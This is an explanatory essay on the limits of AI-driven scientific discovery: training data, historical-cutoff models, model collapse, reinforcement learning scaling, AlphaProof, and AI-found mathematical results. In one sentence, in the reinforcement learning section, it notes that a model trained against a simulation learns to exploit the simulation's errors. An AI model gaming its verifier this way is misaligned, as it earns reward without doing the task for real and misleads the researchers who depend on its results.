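Training on the same examples three or five times did remove the trend. Repetition helped models with few monofacts and hurt those with many. It also raised the calibration error, most of all at high monofact rates, as expected from the lower bound. Repeated training lets a model learn more from a limited supply of text when the goal is prediction. This result suggests that repetition helps discovery less, though the experiment fine-tuned small models on a few thousand examples.

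A training set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, which might also explain the increase in discovery. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 in every set of 10,000 examples, and discovery still increased with the monofact rate. The number of combinations therefore isn't the whole explanation. But raising the monofact rate also meant that the remaining combinations had more examples each. With no monofacts, each combination had two examples. At a rate of 40 percent, 4,000 combinations had one example each, and the other 1,000 had six each. The experiment can't separate the effect of single examples from the effect of these larger groups.

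The experiment also differs from the theory, in which many monofacts in a random sample are a sign that much of the world remains unseen. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead picked examples to reach a chosen monofact rate, which doesn't change the number of undiscovered materials. The practical lesson is that it is better to spread a fixed number of examples over many different cases than to collect several of each.

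They also tested whether monofacts in one science help in another. A model trained only on DNA did poorly on materials, whatever its monofact rate. When a model trained on both, a higher monofact rate in the DNA examples generally improved its results on materials, though not at every step, and at the highest rate it slightly beat a model trained only on materials. So data from another field added a little to data from the field being tested but couldn't replace it.

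### Recovering a database entry

These tests count a discovery only when the model reproduces the recorded answer exactly. That makes scoring easy, but it makes the scores too low in one respect, because good answers that nobody recorded earn no credit. A 200-base sequence allows 600 single-base substitutions, and several might change gene activity in nearly the same way, but only the recorded one counts.

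In other respects they are too generous, because the prompt reveals that an answer exists and, for materials, also gives the positions of the atoms. Removing the positions cut the success rate by about seven percentage points but left the gain from monofacts the same, so the comparison between training sets holds even if the absolute scores are too high. Given only the list of elements, gpt-oss-20b still found 13.9 percent of the materials in 16 attempts.

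Many entries also describe results that specialists would not value. One training example is CeMg₆B, a compound of cerium, magnesium and boron. In the database, it has a positive formation energy and lies 0.366 electronvolts per atom above the stable alternatives, so it would tend to break down. Few chemists would call a correct prediction of its formula a discovery.

The test set also departs from the theory, because the bounds apply to new items from the same source as the training data, and 72 percent of the test materials use combinations of elements absent from training. When Uzunoglu and colleagues tested on new items from the same source, discoveries and false answers rose together, as the theory predicts. On the later materials, the model already put 98 to 99 percent of its probability on unseen formulas whatever the monofact rate, so that share could hardly rise. Additional monofacts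 instead replaced some of the false answers with true ones, which is better than the theory predicts and which it doesn't explain.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether AI can make a much larger advance than next year's database entries. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

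A test of Zahavy's claim would need a training cutoff before 1907. Einstein published his axiom about gravity and acceleration that year and returned to it in a 1911 paper, so a system trained on everything up to 1911 could have read about the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't take.

Developers could also prepare for a test whose answer they know in advance. *The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes a protocol to prevent this. Developers would first submit the system's architecture and training procedure. An expert committee would then pick a historical breakthrough, and the system would train on everything known before it and nothing later.

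Telling a current model to forget the last century doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that later knowledge still slips in, especially when it is only causally related to the question. So several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a model of pre-1918 Polish, gives the sizes of two of these models, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. The largest is probably talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). The last column of the table uses C = 6ND.

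| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, in several versions | 4 billion | 80 billion | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |

talkie has exactly 20 tokens per parameter, and used about 25,000 times less compute than the largest known training run. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion would suit a model of 50 billion parameters and about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, still well over a thousand times below that run. Human text really is the limit here, since nobody can write more of it.

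Much of the old text also contains errors because software read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same compute, models trained on such text reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer software reads the pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Levine and colleagues raise the question of relativity, but Hassabis's test can't be run on talkie because its training text runs fifteen years past the theory. They suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. The results they report are for easier tests. In one, talkie was given a few Python programs and had to write new ones, though nobody had built a digital computer when its training text ended. With 100 attempts per problem,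 models trained on old text solved some problems and slowly improved with scale, but remained far behind models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct program was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given the code for a cipher that shifts each letter forward five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is a sensible but very small inference about undoing an operation.

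Other tests measure how surprised a model is by the future, using the probability it gives to descriptions of events. talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature rose after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise for TypewriterLM across 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Changes in the texts themselves can cause part of such a rise. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) used a model of classical Chinese and histories that narrate events year by year. Surprise at the later years also rose in models whose training text didn't end in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the history it was tested on.

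A model with a historical cutoff can pass or fail the Einstein test for the wrong reasons. It can pass because knowledge from after the cutoff leaked into its training. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text, but the model still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used two current Claude models to help teach it to converse, which introduced modern habits. A project aimed directly at physics had a similar problem. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the base model includes some data from after 1900, so the developer trained a clean version before adding physics texts and reinforcement learning for discovery.

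A model can also fail because it is weak. The conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model, scored 98.2. If talkie can't answer most questions about its own period, its failure to extend that period's science is weak evidence about language models in general. I think Hassabis's test is good in principle, but no model yet exists whose failure would be informative.

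### Training on a model's own output

Developers who run out of human text can have a model write more. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each new model trained on text from the previous one, rare content disappeared and the output became less varied with each generation. They called this model collapse. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, still list it as a risk because AI-assisted papers are becoming part of the literature on which future models will train.

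Rare facts disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose a fact occurs once in a million documents, and a perfectly calibrated model generates a million new documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If none does and the next model trains only on those documents, the fact is permanently lost. On Uzunoglu and colleagues' account, this would be especially bad for discovery because collapse removes the facts that occur only once.

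The usual reply is that collapse comes from replacing the real data, and that developers can avoid it by adding generated data to the real data instead. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the real data are 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and each model is a bell curve fitted to its training numbers by maximum likelihood. With 100 numbers, this method underestimates the variance by 1 percent on average. If each model generates 100 numbers and the next trains only on those, the variance after 100 generations averages 0.99^100, or 37 percent, of the true value. If each batch is instead added to all the earlier data, including the original 100 numbers, the average loss at generation t is 1/(100t²) of the true variance, and the total loss levels off at about 1.6 percent.

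Adding generated data prevents the damage but doesn't by itself teach the model anything new about the world. In the example, even a million generated numbers would estimate the true average no better than the original 100 did. Generated data can teach the model something new when it carries information from another source, such as a verifier's judgment of which outputs are right.

The second stage of Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment provides an example of useful generated text. Claude Opus 5 received the correct answer to each training problem and wrote reasoning that led to it, without mentioning that it had the answer. Generating all the reasoning cost $1,661.63. Models did better with this reasoning than after the first stage, but they had also trained on 4,000 more real examples, so the reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. Every piece of generated text ended in an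 answer from the real data, whereas nothing tied the later models to the original text in the setup that led to collapse in 2024.

### Failed attempts and know-how

Generated text can't replace observations that no one recorded. Bisht and colleagues argue that scientific papers leave out much of what scientists know, and that adding more papers won't fill the gap. Journals favor successful results, and a finished paper omits the false starts that led to it. Suppose 20 laboratories try the same recipe for a compound, one succeeds, and only that one publishes. The recipe works 5 percent of the time, but it has a perfect record in the literature. A model trained on the literature would predict published results very well and still give a chemist bad advice about the recipe.

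The best evidence that failed experiments are valuable training data is a 2016 study by Paul Raccuglia and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues cite. A machine-learning model trained on previously unpublished failed attempts chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds, and did better than experienced chemists. Comparing it with the same model trained without the failures would show more directly how much they contributed. Still, the failures were already in laboratory records, so some of the missing data exists and only needs to be collected.

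The lack of failures in training data may also make models bad at abandoning hypotheses. According to Bisht and colleagues, Ding and Li (2025) found that language models doing simulated research could extend known results in small steps but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. The models in such studies are now at least a year old.

Mathematicians also leave failures out of their papers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) quotes Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked on Erdős's problems with GPT-5 Pro and found it too confident in existing methods. This didn't surprise them, because papers rarely explain why a more obvious strategy doesn't work. Yet a few months later AI systems drawing on much the same literature were solving famous problems, so the missing failures can't have been an absolute barrier. A likely reason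 is that a system with a proof checker can produce thousands of failures and learn from them. Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences, where failures come slowly.

Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words, is harder to supply. Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for solid materials that conduct lithium in batteries. Experienced researchers know which published recipes regularly produce impurities, and which conductivity measurements reflect the shape of the sample instead of the material. They may also recognize that a curve looks wrong before they can say why. A laboratory could write some of this down. More text won't help with whatever can't be written down, which a system would have to learn from raw measurements, video or its own experiments. Bisht and colleagues present the missing know-how as a gap in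 what models read, but it is mostly a gap in experimental data.

Bisht and colleagues also argue that a model trained on published science learns its consensus and so will tend to reject ideas that contradict it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers believed impossible. Other scientists were hostile for years, but the pattern came from what are now called quasicrystals, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. That is a guess, and most human experts also rejected it. Shechtman had read the same textbooks as they had, but he had also made the measurement himself.

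## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A language model has no laboratory as Shechtman did, but in mathematics and programming a verifier can serve a similar purpose to his measurement by checking the model's ideas independently of what people have written. Since OpenAI released o1, an early "reasoning" model, in 2024, developers have used more and more compute to train models with such checks.

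### How a verifier turns compute into data

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical reinforcement learning procedure. In each training step, the model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 attempts at each. An attempt is a chain of reasoning of up to about 12,000 tokens, followed by a solution. A program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average mark for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, and the adjusted model writes the next batch of attempts.

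The model learns from its own reasoning, so people don't have to write out solutions. They supply the problems and, unless a proof checker verifies the model's work, the correct answers.

If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has only a 1.6 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16. So the problems have to be hard but within reach, and the model needs some initial ability, which it gets from pretraining on human text.

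AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed people at Go, chess and shogi, needed no human examples. It played against itself, and the rules determined who had won. But every game of chess starts from the same position, and self-play can reach all the others from there. Mathematics has no such starting position, so a system that learns by proving statements needs a large supply of them.

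### AlphaProof's 80 million problems

Google DeepMind built that supply for AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean. Its core is a transformer with only 3 billion parameters (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The developers pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 single proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. Given an unfinished proof, the network suggests next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program follows the most promising suggestions, and Lean rejects any invalid step.

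Very few problems existed in Lean, so the developers trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate them from ordinary language, starting with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. Later, they had the model translate problems whose correct Lean version they already knew, and kept the translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to it. The translator produced about 80 million Lean versions of about 1 million human-written problems. A large share were mistranslations, and on a test of 50 Olympiad problems the translator was right 60 percent of the time. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

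During the main training phase, the system attempted these problems repeatedly, with random instructions to prove or disprove each one. It stored every verified proof or disproof, and these supplied 90 percent of the network's training data. The other 10 percent came from Mathlib. The developers left failed attempts out of the training data and used them only to decide which problems to retry and how long to search. AlphaProof therefore learned from its failures less directly than the model in Khatri and colleagues' procedure, where a wrong attempt lowers the probability of similar ones.

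This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, and learning from the human proofs in Mathlib took about 10.

The table shows the share of past competition problems that the finished system solved. The first set comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry problems, and the second from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

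| Compute per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, compute per problem grows 360,000-fold and the success rate roughly doubles. The method also changes in the last two rows, where Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the one problem AlphaProof has to solve, such as special cases and generalizations, and the network trains on them. The network's weights therefore change during use, an ability that *LLM Daydreaming* said language models lacked.

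At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the five non-geometry problems, spending two to three days on each. These included the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Together, AlphaProof and a separate system for geometry scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

However, extra search couldn't make up for less training. The fully trained network solved about 30 percent of the Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, and versions from earlier in training couldn't reach that level even with far more steps.

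The problems AlphaProof worked on all came from competitions or similar sources and used a fixed library of concepts. Hubert and colleagues think research mathematics will be harder because it requires adding new concepts to the library.

### The argument from experience

David Silver, who worked on both AlphaZero and AlphaProof, co-wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They argue that AI has come a long way by imitating human data, but that the next generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. One example of such experience is attempting a proof and having Lean check it. Silver and Sutton also wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). This is close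 to Cunningham's view that learning from human judgment rarely takes a model beyond human experts.

AlphaProof partly supports this. It generated nearly all the proofs it learned from, and this experience made it far better than the network that had only imitated human proofs. But it still needed 300 billion tokens of human writing to start and a million problems posed by people to work on.

The main objection is that most sciences have no cheap way to check a model's answers. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took about 7,400 training steps. At 768 attempts per step, which is fewer than that run used, a run of that length would require 5.7 million checks. If each check were a $100 laboratory test, the tests alone would cost more than $500 million, and most would take days or weeks. Simulations could replace some of the tests, but a model trained against a simulation also learns to exploit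 the simulation's errors.

A developer could instead train a model on problems whose answers are easy to check and use it on problems whose answers are hard to check. There is some evidence that this works within mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI tested a model on First Proof while the model was still in training. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems in specialized fields that require full proofs, which are hard to check without experts. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model could already solve two of the problems, and it solved at least three more as training continued. OpenAI at first believed that a sixth proof was probably right but later concluded that it was wrong.

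This wasn't a controlled experiment. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and they picked the best of several attempts on some problems. OpenAI also didn't say how it was training the model. Still, the model improved within days on problems that no program could mark. This is little evidence about whether the skill would carry over to research in chemistry or biology, which is much further from the training problems than one kind of mathematics is from another.

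### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one AI chip, measuring how ability grows with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Their scaling law has a different shape from the one for pretraining:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct attempts after training with compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is a ceiling that the model approaches but never reaches. M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, the ceiling is 60 percent, and B is 1. The model is right 40 percent of the time at compute M, 56 percent at ten times M, and just under 60 percent at a hundred times M.

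When Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, it closely predicted the second half. But the ceiling depends on the model and training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model beat the original 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This suggests that compute, model size and training recipe are complements.

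The number of training problems might be another such input. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 53,000 problems and used more compute to repeat them, while AlphaProof had 1,500 times as many. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of the amount of training data to future work, so their ceilings could partly reflect a shortage of problems. They also tested mainly on problems of the same kind as the training set, which shows how fast a model masters a type of problem but not how soon it could solve an open one.

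In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that this kind of scaling was about to become too expensive. He compared two charts OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it about half as much, from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for the o3 model fits this, with a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

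Ord attributes the poor return to a lack of information. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Early on, this inefficiency hardly mattered. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9 percent. If the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord thought reinforcement learning could be scaled up tenfold once more without greatly increasing total compute, and that most later gains would have to come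 from longer reasoning. He estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next through reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in its compute.

Ord had to read these slopes from OpenAI's charts, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis, and his estimates assume that recipes stay the same. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes do. But it also says that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin, and that recipes have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference compute made possible before. For example, more search couldn't make up for the limitations of early versions of AlphaProof.

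That last point matters most for discovery, because Ord's ratio of 100 to 10,000 applies only to problems that a model can already sometimes solve. Research since then, including *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), has begun to look for better ways to use the compute that goes into sampling attempts. Companies publish too little to show whether the gains from reinforcement learning have become as small as Ord expected.

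### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI tested how inference compute affects the chance of making a real discovery. It used a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid so that diagonals count too. If neighboring points are 1/5 apart, each point is one unit from the points 5 steps along its row or column, and also from those 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each interior point then has 12 partners instead of 4. Well-chosen finer spacings give more. The number of partners grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and offered $500 for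 a disproof. The best upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3) pairs, far above what his grid achieves.

OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof gives arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for arbitrarily large n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the number of pairs per point grows by about 1 percent each time the number of points doubles, so the arrangements eventually have more pairs than any grid of the same size. The advantage appears only for enormous sets. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* shows a simplified arrangement of 1,345 points with 5,916 pairs, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

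The model reached this result by replacing the grid's number system. Points on a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory studies many richer systems, which behave like grids in higher dimensions and can be projected onto a plane. The model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer system at each step. The natural idea of taking larger and larger pieces of one richer system only leads back to Erdős's bound, according to Sawin, quoted in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. The model used tools that number theorists had known for decades to show that enough suitable systems exist.

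This is very close to what Patel asked for in 2023, a connection between two known things that people hadn't put together. The mathematician Thomas Bloom listed what a human would have needed to find it: serious time on the problem, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving the construction into other number systems, and knowledge of a specialized branch of number theory. Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly considered a similar approach but gave it up because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he said that AI systems can pursue such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

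OpenAI says it used a general-purpose reasoning model and had neither trained it specifically for mathematics nor built software to guide its search through proof strategies. Staff were testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and published a simpler and somewhat more general version.

OpenAI then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. According to Understanding AI, the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest token budget. That is a high rate for a problem that had been open for 80 years. If separate runs are independent, four of them have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one proof, so once the model existed, a handful of long runs would probably have been enough.

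The figure is for a single problem, though, and OpenAI ran the test because the model had already solved it. The success rate on the other open problems in the collection was presumably lower, and for many it may have been zero. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports the results of running GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics questions. As the runs accumulated, the share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed to level off below 50 percent. All the available runs of all models together solved 57 percent. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

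Shortly after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available model GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. A hint can replace a lot of compute. If a model picks at random among 1,000 plausible strategies, a hint that identifies the right one can reduce the number of attempts it needs by a factor of up to 1,000. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it.

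The case suggests that human text wasn't the limit in this part of mathematics, since all the ingredients were in the literature. Inference compute alone wasn't enough either, because GPT-5.5 apparently needed a hint that the newer internal model didn't. OpenAI hasn't explained what made the internal model better, so the improvement could come from more reinforcement learning, better pretraining or a changed architecture. It published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't count the strategies that failed.

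Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because a disproof can come from patient trial and error, whereas he thought a proof would have required deep insight. But he expected AI to soon find solutions that people couldn't dismiss by saying the problem was easier than it had looked, and the proofs of the following autumn showed that he was right.

### Scientific questions where longer reasoning helped less

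Longer reasoning had brought much smaller gains on questions from the laboratory sciences half a year earlier. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to break real research projects into 43 typical tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum, and wrote 1,125 questions about them. GPT-5 scored between 60 and 75 percent on these questions, depending on the field, compared with 86 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions. The table shows GPT-5's results with longer reasoning.

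| Field | Questions | Medium reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 70% | 69% |
| Chemistry | 276 | 53% | 60% |
| Materials | 486 | 74% | 75% |
| Physics | 163 | 58% | 60% |

With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly four to eight points, so only the gain in chemistry might be real. Some reasoning is clearly better than none, because DeepSeek-R1 did better in all four fields than DeepSeek-V3.1, which shares its base model but doesn't reason at length. When asked whether a molecule meets a standard rule of thumb for drugs, R1 scored 100 percent and V3.1 scored 65 percent.

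Model size showed a similar pattern. The full GPT-5 beat its two smaller versions, but it was only slightly better than the older o3 and clearly worse on 8 of the 43 tasks. Song and colleagues concluded that both size and reasoning had diminishing returns.

Song and colleagues also found that the best models from four companies tended to fail on the same questions and often gave the same wrong answers. In chemistry and physics, the correlations between the models' scores across tasks were all above 0.8. They think the cause is probably similar pretraining data and objectives, not architecture. This is plausible, but models would also fail together on questions that are hard for everyone, and even experts would find some of the tasks practically impossible without special software.

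One result goes against the plateau. Song and colleagues collected the 86 questions that the leading models most often got wrong. Every model scored below 12 percent, but GPT-5 Pro, which cost 12 times as much to run, answered 9 that all the others had missed. This may slightly overstate GPT-5 Pro's advantage if the choice of questions depended on the other models' mistakes. It still suggests that much longer reasoning can solve a few problems that somewhat longer reasoning can't.

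The models did better on some whole projects than on the questions. In one, they had to find the most easily polarized compound among 1.37 million candidates by proposing some, receiving calculated values, and proposing more. The calculation served as a fast verifier of each proposal. Three reasoning models found the best compound within 100 proposals, although none of them was good at answering questions about such compounds. A random search of 100 candidates would find it about once in 14,000 tries. The models did worse at planning multi-step chemical syntheses, where they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions. The older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, beat the reasoning models at this, and traditional software did at least as well as any of them.

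Song and colleagues tested no model later than the GPT-5 generation, so the plateau they found applies to models from 2025. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (July 2026) tests whether models can draw sound scientific conclusions from data. More advanced models more often identified the goal of a task and the relevant variables, but they still had trouble choosing a suitable analysis, correctly describing how the variables are related, and limiting their conclusions to what the evidence supports. A verifier that checks only final answers trains these skills indirectly at best, since a model can choose a poor analysis and still get the right answer.

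## Mathematical discoveries of 2025 and 2026 and what they took

In mathematics, a proof checker examines every step, so a model can't succeed with a poor analysis that happens to reach the right answer. Models have also made their greatest discoveries in mathematics. For most of these, developers or reporters have disclosed something about the model, the inference compute, the guidance people gave, and the earlier work behind the result.

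In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch in which Gemini models keep revising the programs that score best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Tested on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. But it could work only on problems where a program can score partial solutions, and it improved numerical results instead of writing proofs.

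### Ten results for $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. One was the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit on how densely equal balls can fill a high-dimensional space. In another, Astra constructed a group (an algebraic structure that describes symmetry) that simpler groups can't approximate in a particular sense. Mathematicians had long wondered whether such a group existed.

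OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $200 per result. In a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the estimate to mean up to $2,000 per result, but OpenAI's wording supports the lower figure.

Neither figure includes the failures. Harvey (2026) reported in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success, but the company didn't disclose how many. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that it had tried about 500. If that is true and each attempt cost $200 whether or not it succeeded, the total was $100,000, or $10,000 for each of the 10 results. That is 50 times the advertised price, but still little compared with the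 salary of a mathematician who spends years on one of these problems.

The results also drew on more human work than OpenAI first suggested. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. The key step in the result on groups combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI had claimed that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected this. The dates matter more than the dispute over credit for the question of what limits discovery, because the ideas behind the groups result had been in print for seven years and nobody had combined them.

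The evidence on how much the results depended on Astra is mixed. The newsletter Generative AI reports that Henry Yuen, a Columbia researcher, solved half of one of the ten problems in 2016, and that GPT-5.5 made no progress on the other half about a month before Astra solved it. But Harvey reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic got Claude Fable, a public model, to reproduce roughly half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Claude's task was easier in one respect, because Alpöge gave it problems he already knew an AI could solve, whereas Astra's came from a longer list that included some it couldn't.

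### An attack on HAWK

A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a discovery that cost about 50 times as much as all ten of OpenAI's combined. Its July 2026 report *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage costs. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

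The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and according to PostQuantum.com, its designers withdrew it the next day.

Some of the human guidance was encouragement to aim higher. Willison quotes a prompt in which the researcher told Claude that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Hobbyists had used similar prompts on Erdős problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, recalls that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. He and a friend did better by misleading it into thinking the problem was easier than it was. Such prompts add no mathematical knowledge,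 so at least some of the early failures came from models giving up too soon.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this by smoothing out the motion. On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a breakdown can happen. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward as it grows longer and thinner. The terms in the equations that describe the motion grow without limit but almost cancel, so the outside force stays smooth.

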